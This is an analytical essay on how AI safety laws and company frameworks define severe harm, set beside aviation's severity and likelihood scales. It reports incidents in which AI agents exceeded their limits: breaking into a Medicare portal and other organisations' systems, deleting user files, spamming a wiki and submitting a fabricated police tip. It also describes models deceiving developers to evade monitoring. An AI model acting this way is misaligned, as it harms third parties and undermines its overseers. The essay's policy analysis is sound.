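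The check also depends on the AI Office having enough capable staff. The experts who led the drafting made this point when the Code came out. They wanted the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people and worried that nobody there had time to follow developments at the frontier. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter to EU leaders whose signatories, including members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, object that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results.

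People outside the office get much less information. Providers must publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. A rival company or a journalist may therefore be unable to find out exactly where a provider has set its tiers, whereas the point at which the FAA's catastrophic class begins is public.

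Adding a casualty figure to Article 3(65) wouldn't solve this. The two companies with different lines for nerve agents could agree that an attack with 50 deaths would be catastrophic and still disagree about which model makes such an attack too likely. California has a number, but its developers still set their own capability thresholds. A common tier for each of the four named risks would do more to make providers easier to compare. The AI Office could move towards one by issuing guidance on the Act, since signatories have agreed to interpret the Code in line with such guidance.

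### Amendment and enforcement

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 without changing its approach to severity. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) revised the meaning of "safety component" and defined two sizes of company, but left systemic risk and serious incidents alone. It requires the Commission to publish its assessment of whether codes of practice are adequate, where the Commission could say whether self-chosen tiers are working. It also requires the EU to give the AI Office adequate resources for enforcement, without specifying an amount.

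The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies whose models pose systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their duties.

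The Commission has also publicly mentioned its strongest powers. When a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents on 11 September, a spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A company therefore can't treat its own tiers as final.

How the Commission will judge those tiers is still unknown. According to Uuk, in the autumn it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had, whether any had affected the EU, and how they had changed their risk assessments and safeguards in response. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that formal investigations of both companies could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing their replies.

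The first dispute may be about whether the Act covers models that are still in testing. The Act exempts research, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. The models that broke into Hugging Face and other organisations were in testing at the time. According to Stanciuc's account of the Bloomberg report, the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers this. If it doesn't, the Commission could lose the case without anyone having to decide how much harm makes a risk systemic.

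## Which harms each definition counts and which it leaves out

Two AI incidents in the summer of 2026 did little measurable damage, but both led to government complaints and to changes at the companies responsible. These incidents and four hypothetical events show where the definitions differ on what counts as harm.

### The Philadelphia tip and the Medicare breach

On 18 July, during an automated test at Anthropic, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a tip through a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip offered possible information about a case, but the model had made that information up. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the tip was marked as spam in the website's records and nobody forwarded it to investigators. It named no suspect, so the direct harm was one false entry in a database.

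Anthropic told Philadelphia police about Claude's false homicide tip on 7 October, 81 days after the event. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reported that the police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the tip and similar cases as having "minimal real-world impact". The company notified each US government agency involved and briefed the White House. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that it also cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

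The other incident happened in Australia on 19 June. An OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines broke into a statistics portal run for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public files and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI told the government it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or deleted data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

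The political response was much larger than the known damage. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese ordered an urgent review and asked for advice on whether to refer the matter to the federal police. The government also formed a taskforce, and the breach strengthened its case for introducing AI safety legislation in 2027. Albanese objected partly to how OpenAI had reported the breach. The company had emailed an inbox meant for security tips from the public, and the prime minister's office didn't hear about it until nine days later.

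### Six events under four definitions

The four invented events cover the range between these incidents and a mass disaster:

- One death: a health app built on a frontier model gives a user the wrong dose of a medicine, and the user dies.
- A $2 billion cyberattack: a model acting without human supervision wipes a manufacturer's data and ruins its machines in one night, without injuring anyone.
- 60 deaths: a novice uses expert-level help from a model to make a nerve agent and releases it in a railway station.
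- 5,000 deaths: a model gives similar help with an engineered pathogen, which causes one outbreak.

The table applies every law to each event, regardless of where the event happened or whether the models were large enough to be covered. The aviation column uses the FAA's counts, even though the events involve no aircraft and the FAA excludes deliberate harm.

| Event | Aviation, by analogy | OpenAI's severe harm | California's SB 53 | EU law |
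|---|---|---|---|---|
| False police tip | Minimal: no injury or damage | No: no deaths and almost no cost | No: no injury or large property loss | Probably not: none of the listed harms |
| Medicare breach | Minimal: no injury or damage | No: no deaths and little known cost | No: no injury or large property loss | Perhaps: reportable if the breach counts as serious |
| One death | Hazardous: 1–2 deaths | No: far below thousands | Not catastrophic; reportable if loss of control caused the death | Serious incident, but one death doesn't make a risk systemic |
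| $2 billion cyberattack | Minimal under the FAA's order, since nobody is hurt | No: far below hundreds of billions | Yes, if over $1 billion of the loss is property | Yes: large-scale cyberattacks are a named systemic risk |
| 60 deaths | Catastrophic: 3 or more deaths | No: below thousands | Yes, if the model materially contributed | Yes: weapons are a named systemic risk |
| 5,000 deaths | Catastrophic: 3 or more deaths | Yes | Yes, if the model materially contributed | Yes: weapons are a named systemic risk |

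Only OpenAI's definition leaves out the nerve agent attack. The company would probably still guard against it, because the same ability could be used to kill thousands. The definition matters more for the cyberattack, because a model might be able to do $2 billion of damage but not $200 billion.

The aviation scales classify the cyberattack differently. The FAA's table grades harm to people and aircraft, so it has no entry for a ruined factory with no casualties. ICAO's general table would class the same event as catastrophic if it destroyed equipment. ICAO's alternative sample scale puts a loss above 30 per cent of an organisation's annual budget in its worst class, so a $2 billion loss would be catastrophic for a company with a $5 billion budget but not, by that test, for one with a $10 billion budget.

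Aviation's severity scale is meant to grade every outcome, but it considers only the kinds of harm on its list. A large financial loss may therefore get the lowest class, even though an injury as minor as a sprained wrist counts toward severity.

The sample scale counts sustained hostile coverage in the international press as catastrophic, so a safety manager at OpenAI who applied it literally might put the Medicare breach in the same class as a fatal crash. Counting press coverage this way makes sense for an organisation listing threats to itself, but the resulting class indicates very little about harm to Australians.

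Only the EU's definition counts harm to rights. Suppose the Philadelphia tip had named an innocent neighbour, and the police had searched that person's home. The neighbour would have been wronged, but without an injury or a large property loss. The aviation, OpenAI and SB 53 definitions have no obvious place for such a harm, but under the EU's it might be a serious incident if it breached an obligation that protects fundamental rights.

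Even the EU's broader list has gaps. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that when OpenAI's agents filled a German wiki with messages, the incident was not clearly a security breach or a serious harm.

### Dollars for each death

A definition that sets a number of deaths beside a sum of money implies an exchange rate between the two. On the lowest reading, OpenAI's "thousands" means 1,000 people and its "hundreds of billions" means $100 billion, or $100 million per death. SB 53's figures of 50 people and $1 billion give $20 million per death. If these ratios were precise, OpenAI would require five times as much financial loss as California to match one death.

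The ratios can't support a strong conclusion. If "thousands" means 9,000 and "hundreds of billions" means $200 billion, OpenAI's ratio is about $22 million per death, almost the same as California's. With 2,000 deaths and $900 billion, it is $450 million. The ratios also leave out injuries, which both definitions count alongside deaths.

The history of SB 53 is a better reason for caution about treating these ratios as the value of a life. The July 2025 draft set thresholds of 100 people and $1 billion, or $10 million per person. Legislators later reduced the number of people to 50 but kept the $1 billion, which doubled the ratio to $20 million per person. The legislative analyses don't explain the change, and it seems unlikely that legislators had decided a life was worth twice as much.

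The US Department of Transportation uses a different kind of figure, called the value of a statistical life, when it judges whether a safety measure is worth its cost. Economists estimate such values from what people will give up for a small reduction in risk. If 10,000 people would each pay $500 to remove a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $5 million to prevent one expected death. (The numbers here are only an illustration.)

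That value helps officials decide how much to spend on prevention. The ratios for OpenAI and California come from pairs of thresholds, and reaching either threshold is enough to meet the definition, so nobody has to weigh deaths against money. A ratio above the department's value would suggest only that OpenAI's financial threshold is hard to reach compared with its threshold for deaths, not that OpenAI cares more about lives than the department does.

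### When one model causes many small harms

In July 2026, software developers reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had deleted their files, and in some cases whole databases, without permission. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an entry in the OECD's intergovernmental AI incident monitor, groups these losses together. SB 53's definition probably wouldn't, because each deletion looks like a separate incident. One developer's lost database is unlikely to be worth $1 billion, so the losses could count as minor under the law however many there were.

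People who catalogue incidents have to make the same choice. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases, has one entry for the Medicare breach, a break-in at one portal, and one for a phishing campaign that imitated Australian government services and had thousands of victims. This isn't a problem for a library of cases, but it makes the number of entries a poor measure of harm.

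Aviation also classifies one occurrence at a time, but it combines the class with a rate. Suppose a faulty seat belt kills one passenger per million flights. Each death counts as hazardous under the FAA's order, and no single accident would put the fault in the worst class. But if airlines make 40 million flights a year with that seat belt, the rate predicts 40 deaths a year, so safety staff can see the problem without treating 40 accidents as one.

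The same arithmetic is more alarming for a widely used AI model. If people ask a health app five billion questions a year and one answer in a million leads to a death, 5,000 people die each year, as many as in the pathogen example. As in the earlier health-app example, the EU's definition could cover these deaths, but SB 53's wouldn't.

OpenAI's definition doesn't require the deaths to come from a single incident, so 5,000 scattered deaths could reach its threshold. But the company could argue that the risk fails its "instantaneous or irremediable" test, because staff would correct the dosing errors once they noticed them.

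The European aviation scheme shows how scattered deaths can be added up. It assigns a value of 10,000 to an accident with one possible death and no remaining barrier. Five thousand such accidents would total 50 million, fifty times the value of a crash in the scheme's top band.

There is still a good argument for the single-incident condition. If a product has a billion users, even a tiny error rate produces a large total, which alone doesn't show whether the product is dangerous. The health app might also prevent 20,000 deaths by sending people to hospital sooner. An airline can at least compare its accident rate with those of other airlines, but only the AI company knows how many medical questions its model answered. A law that added up every harm would need that number and an estimate of what would have happened without the app.

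The condition in SB 53 avoids those calculations, but it leaves out a steady loss of life that a rate would show. Reporting a rate for each kind of harm, separately from the catastrophic threshold, would address this better than stretching the word "incident" to cover a year of unrelated deaths.

### What happens below the threshold

Companies say they still manage harms that fall below the high threshold for severe harm. OpenAI points to its other safeguards, and it has usage policies and a process for detecting, investigating and reporting incidents. The false tip and the Medicare breach in 2026 give this claim some support. Both were far below the threshold, and each company investigated, told the affected organisation and disclosed what had happened.

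OpenAI has also made reporting more regular. On 16 September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme for tracking and disclosing cases where its models behave in unintended ways. It released six reports with the framework, all about behaviour from the previous six months. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company was also introducing a new way to report safety problems internally.

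The weakness is that the companies largely choose what to disclose and when. OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, and the company took another 29 days to email the Australian agency. If the EU's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches had applied from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report to a regulator by 17 August, or by 27 August under a 15-day deadline.

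California does have a 15-day deadline, but only for what SB 53 calls a critical safety incident. The text in AGORA's collection lists four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), or changes or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury
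- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

California therefore has a second threshold far below 50 casualties. If an agent escapes its operator's control, shuts down a building's heating and injures one resident, the developer has to report it. It's less clear whether the developer has to report the death caused by the health app, because a wrong answer about a dose isn't a loss of control in the ordinary sense and the statute doesn't define the phrase. The duty to report depends on how the model caused the harm, whereas the FAA would classify both accidents by the injuries.

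The law sets no lower threshold for property damage. If a model acting without supervision destroyed $900 million of equipment and injured nobody, the developer probably wouldn't have to report it, unless the model had also deceived its developer in the way the law describes. The false tip and the Medicare breach don't seem to fit any of the four kinds either.

Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, made a similar complaint to Fortune about the wiki episode. He said the transparency laws passed in the US so far "wouldn't actually cover these events" and that voluntary disclosure had limits.

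AI companies do manage harms below their threshold, but often without an outside deadline or a common way to rank them. An airline that found a serious fault wouldn't be as free to decide two months later whether anyone else needed to know.

### Grading an AI incident

The OECD's monitor has a "Severity" field, but two of its labels, "AI incident" and "AI hazard", separate actual harm from possible harm. The monitor labels the GPT-5.6 deletions an "AI incident" because harm occurred. It labels the subject of OECD's *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025) an "AI hazard" because OpenAI was warning about attacks that had not happened. These labels don't show whether a deleted database is worse than a stolen one, or how severe the possible attacks would be.

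Anthropic considers the false tip and the other cases in its October report significantly less severe than four earlier incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of about 481 million transcripts found no further cases "of similar or worse severity".

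In the same assessment, Anthropic explains how severe it considers the four hacking incidents mostly by describing the models' behaviour. It notes that Claude kept to the exercises it had been given, didn't coordinate with other agents and never tried to hide its actions. These facts are worth recording, but they measure misbehaviour rather than harm. Staff may catch a model scheming against its developer before it does any damage, and an obedient model could still help someone kill 60 people.

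A scale modelled on aviation would grade both the actual harm and the harm that might reasonably have followed. The two incidents show why both are useful. The police site marked the false tip as spam, so a barrier outside Anthropic kept it from investigators. In Australia, the portal held non-sensitive information, which limited the damage more than anything OpenAI did. If the same agent had found a similar weakness in a system that held patient records, the outcome could have been much worse. A European aviation assessor would ask how many other barriers remained.

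Assessors would struggle to agree on the possible harm, as they do in aviation. One might imagine leaked medical histories, while another might reply that systems with patient records are better protected. An AI scale would still be more informative if it published grades for both actual and possible harm, with the reasons for each, because readers could see whether a high score came from real damage or from an assessor's scenario.

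### Evidence from minor incidents

Whether small AI incidents are worth grading depends largely on whether they warn of large ones. A company that ignores minor incidents loses its best evidence about serious ones if the two usually share a cause. But a long record of deleted files and false tips may be of little help if mass deaths are more likely to come from a person who quietly uses a model to make a weapon.

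Two examples offer some support for grading such incidents. Fortune reported in July that some safety experts thought the Hugging Face break-in might show that OpenAI's models had already reached the company's Critical threshold. Anthropic's four hacking incidents had a common cause, a configuration mistake that connected tests built by the same outside partner to the internet. Anyone who spotted the first incident promptly could have looked for the same mistake elsewhere.

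Four cases from one faulty setup are still too few to establish a pattern. Researchers would need counts of incidents at each level of severity over several years. They would also need to know the amount of use, because ten breaches in a thousand agent runs would be a much worse record than ten in a billion, and how thoroughly each company searched, because a company with a low count may have searched less. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a batch that contained the fourth incident.

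Investigators would need to know what caused a minor incident and a later one to connect the two. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) proposes giving them access to activity logs, documentation of the system and details of the tools an agent used. It divides possible causes into features of the system (such as its training data), circumstances (such as a malicious instruction hidden in a web page) and errors (such as misunderstanding a request). If graver incidents repeatedly had the same causes as earlier minor ones, that would strongly support aviation's practice of recording everything.

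California may publish the first official count. From January 2027, its Office of Emergency Services must report each year, in anonymised, combined form, on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The law doesn't require a breakdown by severity, and the individual reports are exempt from the state's public records act. A count limited to critical safety incidents would also leave out most of the minor events researchers need for the comparison.

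## How the starting point of the worst class changes what is accepted

Aviation ties each severity class to a limit on likelihood, so moving an outcome into or out of the worst class can change the standard that an airline, airport or manufacturer has to meet, even when the hazard hasn't changed.

### ICAO's grid

ICAO's example grid combines five severity classes with five levels of likelihood, from "frequent" (likely to occur many times) to "extremely improbable" (almost inconceivable). It rates each combination as intolerable, tolerable or acceptable. The organisation must reduce an intolerable risk immediately or stop the activity. It can continue with a tolerable risk if it takes suitable precautions, though a manager may have to approve this. An acceptable risk needs no further measures.

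| Likelihood | Catastrophic | Hazardous | Major | Minor | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Intolerable | Intolerable | Intolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable |
| Occasional | Intolerable | Intolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable |
| Remote | Intolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable | Acceptable |
| Improbable | Tolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
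| Extremely improbable | Tolerable | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |

(ICAO's text misprints the codes for two of these cells, the occasional catastrophic and occasional hazardous outcomes, but "intolerable" is the only rating that fits.)

No catastrophic outcome is acceptable as it stands, however unlikely. A hazardous outcome is acceptable at the lowest likelihood.

Suppose a runway ends at an embankment, and assessors think an overrun there is remote but would kill about four people. They class it as catastrophic, which makes the risk intolerable, so the airport must reduce it or stop landings. If the airport installs a bed of crushable material that would limit the harm to serious injuries, the class drops to hazardous, the risk becomes tolerable, and landings can continue. But the airport could get the same rating without changing the runway if it redefined the catastrophic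 class to start at ten deaths.

The change of class changes the rating at only two of the five likelihoods. A remote outcome goes from intolerable to tolerable, and an extremely improbable one goes from tolerable to acceptable.

### A hundredfold difference for designers

The FAA's design rule for large aeroplanes sets stricter limits. A catastrophic failure must be extremely improbable and must not result from a single failure. A hazardous failure must be extremely remote, and a major one must be remote. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, which explains how manufacturers can comply, expresses these terms as average probabilities per flight hour: about one in a billion (10⁻⁹) or less for catastrophic failures, one in 10 million (10⁻⁷) for hazardous ones and one in 100,000 (10⁻⁵) for major ones.

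In the earlier case, a flight-control computer pitches an airliner downwards and kills two passengers. Under the same guidance, this failure is catastrophic, because the FAA tells engineers to read "multiple fatalities" as two or more. The rule's wording alone suggested that it was hazardous. If the failure could kill only one passenger, it would be hazardous.

That one extra death makes the limit a hundred times stricter. Suppose an airliner type has 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, or 75 million hours in total. At the hazardous limit, the fault could occur seven or eight times over the life of the fleet. At the catastrophic limit, the expected number of occurrences is 0.075, so the chance of the fault ever occurring is about 7 per cent.

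The class also affects how engineers build the system. If the failure is hazardous, they may rely on a single sensor, provided it is reliable enough. If the failure is catastrophic, they have to assume that any one part will fail, however unlikely, and show that the aeroplane would survive. They can't count a backup as independent if the same cause could disable both the part and its backup. The requirement to assume a failure is useful because it doesn't depend on anyone's estimate of a very small probability. The FAA also warns that calculations alone are generally not enough to prove that a failure is extremely improbable.

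According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, which promotes aircraft safety, the limit of one in a billion comes from a target of less than one accident per 10 million hours for all of an aircraft's systems together. If a large aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could each cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that total. The limit therefore applies to each type of failure, and the risk for the aircraft as a whole may be a hundred times higher.

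Strict classes can also rank risks in the wrong order. A failure that kills one passenger every 10 million hours meets the hazardous limit. A failure that kills two passengers at once every 100 million hours exceeds the catastrophic limit, although it causes only a fifth as many deaths on average. A regulator might reasonably treat a double fatality as worse than two separate deaths, but it's hard to see why one more death should justify a limit a hundred times stricter.

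Risk grids have the same weakness. ICAO warns that a grid can give a higher rating to a smaller risk and the same rating to very different risks, and it lists Cox's paper *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) among its references. In ICAO's own grid, a frequent negligible outcome and a remote hazardous one are both rated tolerable, though ICAO would expect an organisation to act on the hazardous outcome and not necessarily on the negligible one.

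### The FAA's seven levels of likelihood

For risks that involve several of its offices, the FAA combines the severity classes described earlier with seven levels of likelihood. The last column below assumes 10 million flight hours a year.

| Level | Probability per flight hour | How often it would happen |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 1 in 100,000 or more | More than once every 4 days |
| Infrequent | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | Every 4 days to every month |
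| Extremely infrequent | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | Every month to every year |
| Remote | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | Every 1 to 10 years |
| Extremely remote | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million | Every 10 to 100 years |
| Improbable | 1 in 10 billion to 1 in 1 billion | Every 100 to 1,000 years |
| Extremely improbable | Less than 1 in 10 billion | Less than once every 1,000 years |

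These words don't mean the same thing in every FAA document. "Extremely improbable" starts at one in a billion in the design guidance and at one in 10 billion here.

Assessors plot each outcome on a chart with coloured zones. A red (high) risk requires mitigation, and only the most senior managers can accept it. A yellow (medium) risk is acceptable without further mitigation, but staff must track it. A green (low) risk is acceptable without restriction. The FAA has one chart for commercial aviation and another for general aviation, which covers most other flying. It used accident data to decide where the colours change. The standard for the same outcome can therefore differ between an airliner and a private aircraft.

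The FAA also limits how unlikely assessors can rate an outcome when their analysis relies largely on expert judgment. The lowest likelihood they can assign is "improbable", so they can't use "extremely improbable".

### What the line does in an AI framework

An AI framework does not cover risks below its severe-harm threshold, whereas aviation would still apply a looser limit to them.

Suppose criminals could use a model for a kind of attack that might kill 800 people but couldn't plausibly kill thousands. The risk wouldn't meet OpenAI's severity criterion, so the Preparedness Framework wouldn't require staff to test for the ability or show that the safeguards were adequate. If the attack could kill 8,000 people and the risk met the other four criteria, the framework would require testing, and adequate safeguards once a model reached the High capability threshold.

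Once a model reaches a capability threshold, OpenAI's staff decide how well each safeguard must perform, and the Safety Advisory Group judges whether the remaining risk is small enough. Nobody has records of AI-enabled mass killings that could be used to calculate a frequency.

A company could still borrow aviation's ban on single failures, because the ban doesn't require a frequency. It would have to meet the demanding test of showing that no single failed safeguard could lead to severe harm. Suppose a model refuses dangerous requests, and a second copy of the same model monitors its answers. If the same trick works on both copies, an aviation engineer would count them as one safeguard. OpenAI already uses several kinds of safeguard, but its framework doesn't state a general rule that they must be independent.

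### How much harm lies below the line

The case for a high threshold depends partly on how much of the total harm comes from events below it. The following calculation is only an illustration, because nobody knows the real figures for AI.

We assume that the frequency of events that kill at least n people falls in proportion to n⁻ᵃ, for n between 3 and 1,000,000. The exponent a determines how quickly events become rarer as n increases. If a is 1, events that kill at least 1,000 people are about a tenth as common as events that kill at least 100. When a is smaller, large events are relatively more common, which statisticians call a heavier tail.

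To find the expected deaths from events of a given size, multiply the number of deaths by how often such events happen, then add up the results over the range. The share of expected deaths from events that kill fewer than 1,000 people is:

(1,000¹⁻ᵃ − 3¹⁻ᵃ) ÷ (1,000,000¹⁻ᵃ − 3¹⁻ᵃ)

When a is exactly 1, this formula doesn't work, and the share is ln(1,000 ÷ 3) ÷ ln(1,000,000 ÷ 3) instead.

| Value of a | Share of events below 1,000 deaths | Share of expected deaths from events below 50 deaths | Share of expected deaths from events below 1,000 deaths |
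|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95% | 0.5% | 3% |
| 1 | 99.7% | 22% | 46% |
| 1.5 | 99.98% | 76% | 95% |

If a is 0.5, a framework that excludes every event below 1,000 deaths still covers 97 per cent of expected deaths, which is a strong argument for OpenAI's high threshold. If a is 1.5, the same framework misses 95 per cent of expected deaths, and even California's threshold of 50 misses about three quarters.

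In all three cases, at least 95 per cent of events kill fewer than 1,000 people. A short record of AI accidents would therefore consist almost entirely of smaller events, even if nearly all the expected deaths came from large ones. A few years without a disaster wouldn't show that the distribution of deaths had a thin tail.

The result also depends on the largest event in the calculation. Raising the upper limit to eight billion deaths, roughly everyone alive, cuts the share below 1,000 deaths from 3 to 0.03 per cent when a is 0.5 and from 46 to 27 per cent when a is 1, but hardly changes it when a is 1.5. People who disagree about whether AI could cause human extinction may therefore disagree about the right threshold even if they expect the same number of smaller accidents.

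The real pattern is probably less smooth than this. An engineered pathogen can spread from person to person, so a small release could become a pandemic, whereas a faulty warehouse robot can't kill a million people. The tail is therefore likely to be much heavier for pathogens than for industrial accidents, which is a reason to use different thresholds for different kinds of harm.

Even a very heavy tail doesn't justify ignoring smaller events. If a company could prevent a hundred deaths with a cheap change to a health app, it should make the change, whatever share of the total they are. The calculation helps the company decide where to apply an expensive process, such as months of testing by outside biologists.

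### A thousand deaths and human extinction

A class that starts at 1,000 deaths and has no upper limit includes both an attack that kills 1,000 people and human extinction. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can demand more for the larger risk, but the definition of severe harm doesn't require it to.

One way to distinguish accidents of different sizes is to require the same number of expected deaths at every size. Suppose a regulator would accept a one-in-10,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 3 people, which is 0.0003 expected deaths a year. For an accident that kills 3,000 people, the probability would have to be a thousand times lower, or one in 10 million a year, to give the same figure.

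By the same rule, the chance of an event that killed eight billion people would have to be below about one in 27 trillion a year. Nobody could demonstrate a chance that low. The FAA doesn't let assessors claim even one in 100 billion per flight hour based on expert opinion, and estimates of extinction risk from AI rely heavily on opinion. Many people would also say that extinction is worse than the deaths alone, because nobody would be left to recover.

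A limit based on expected deaths is therefore useful for comparing 3 deaths with 3,000, but it does not work for the largest risks. For those, a company would need another kind of rule, such as the ban on single failures or a ban on developing certain abilities.

### The British limit for 50 deaths

Other safety regulators have written rules that become stricter as the possible death toll rises. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), used frequency–fatality curves. Each curve shows how often accidents are expected to kill at least a given number of people, with the number of deaths along the bottom of the chart and the frequency up the side. The regulator can draw a limit on the same chart and see where the curve crosses it.

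HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) sets one point on such a limit. An accident at a major industrial site that could kill 50 or more people is an intolerable risk if its estimated frequency is more than one in 5,000 per year. HSE had in mind cases such as a chemical plant next to a housing estate.

HSE based the limit on a decision about the industrial installations on Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary. After experts had studied the risk to people living nearby and Parliament had discussed their reports, ministers decided that the risk was just tolerable after improvements. HSE warned that the limit might not suit very different dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium, so it should not be applied directly to AI.

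The 50-death figure is a single point, so anyone who wants a limit for larger accidents has to choose how steeply it should fall. If expected deaths stay the same, an accident that kills 5,000 people must be a hundred times rarer, or no more than one in 500,000 per year. A regulator particularly concerned about large disasters might make the limit fall with the square of the death toll, which would give one in 50 million. (Both figures are illustrations, not HSE limits.)

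California's SB 53 sets almost the same threshold for the number of people harmed but gives no frequency. A developer therefore can't use it to check whether an estimated risk is too high, as an operator could with HSE's limit.

HSE's limit applies to each site separately. If 100 sites each had a one-in-5,000 risk a year, such an accident would happen about once every 50 years on average. A limit for each AI model would have the same problem, because the total risk would rise with the number of models.

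### The FAA's rule for rocket launches

The FAA takes another approach to rockets, which can do far more damage than most aircraft if they fall on a city. Its *High Consequence Event Protection* (2024) explains a rule based on how many people a failure would hurt if it happened. Engineers assume that the rocket has failed in a particular way, such as losing control of its direction, and calculate the average number of casualties among people outside the areas that the launch operator controls. The FAA calls this figure "conditional expected casualties".

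If the figure is no more than 0.001 for any reasonably foreseeable failure in any significant period of flight, the operator needs no further protection against high-consequence events. Above that, the operator usually needs a flight safety system, which can end the flight before the rocket endangers people. The system must meet a stricter standard if the figure is above 0.01. Instead of using such a system, an operator can show that the vehicle is already reliable enough.

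The FAA decides how reliable a rocket must be by comparing it with aircraft. Small private and business aircraft have about 7.8 fatal accidents per million flights, and each accident kills an average of about 0.01 people on the ground. Large commercial aircraft have about 0.78 fatal accidents per million flights, and the FAA uses an average of about one death per accident. It draws a straight line between these two points on a logarithmic chart and uses the line to set the failure rate it will tolerate for a rocket.

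When the possible harm is a hundred times greater, the line makes the permitted failure rate only ten times lower, so expected casualties per flight can be ten times higher. An FAA presentation, also called *High Consequence Event Protection* (2021), says society is often less tolerant of one event with ten casualties than of ten events with one each. A rule that fully reflected that view would make the permitted failure rate more than a hundred times lower for the same increase in harm. The FAA's line reflects the safety record of existing aircraft, which isn't necessarily what the public would choose.

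The FAA calculates that an operator would need about 87,000 flights without a failure to have 50 per cent confidence that the failure rate was below 8 in a million flights. By the same arithmetic, showing a rate below one in a billion per hour would take almost 700 million hours without a failure. Aircraft designers therefore can't prove by test flights alone that they meet their limits, and have to analyse how combinations of parts might fail.

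The launch rule is current. The FAA (2026) announced in March that all launch and reentry licences would now fall under the regulations that contain it. The protection may change, however, because an FAA committee's *SpARC450 Recommendation Report* recommends redefining it.

This may be the easiest aviation rule to adapt to AI, because its main test can be applied without knowing how often failures happen. A company could assume that someone had bypassed a model's safeguards, estimate how many people that person could hurt, and require stronger protection for a larger number. OpenAI already requires stronger protection for Critical than for High, but it doesn't base the difference on a casualty estimate.

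The estimate would be much harder to make for AI. Engineers know roughly where the pieces of a rocket will land and how many people live there, but they can't predict an attacker's choices or how a government will respond to an outbreak. Experts might produce figures that differ by a factor of a thousand, but a regulator would still learn more from that range than from the single label "severe harm".

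### Adjusting the definition

ICAO warns about assessors who "cook" definitions to reach the green zone. An airline that does this may avoid the cost of fixing a runway hazard. Similarly, an AI company that writes its own definition of severe harm could avoid months of testing or a delayed release. OpenAI both writes its definition and decides which risks meet it, and in 2025 it replaced "many individuals" with "thousands". The change doesn't show that OpenAI was trying to avoid work, though it had an incentive to.

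The best reply is that outsiders can check a published definition. Anyone can compare OpenAI's 2023 and 2025 texts and ask why the definition changed. If an airline employee lowers one severity rating in an internal register, outsiders may never find out. OpenAI's severity test is also harder to manipulate than it looks, because a risk meets it if even one plausible chain of events leads to thousands of deaths. An assessor can't exclude a risk by pointing to a milder, more likely outcome.

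This reply covers only the definition, and a company under pressure could also decide that a chain of events isn't believable, that a model falls just short of a capability threshold, or that its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI sets in advance the test scores that suggest a model may have reached a threshold, but the Safety Advisory Group makes the decision after considering all the evidence. For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, its capability evaluations and its reasons for going ahead. Outsiders can criticise those reasons but have no maximum risk to check the result against.

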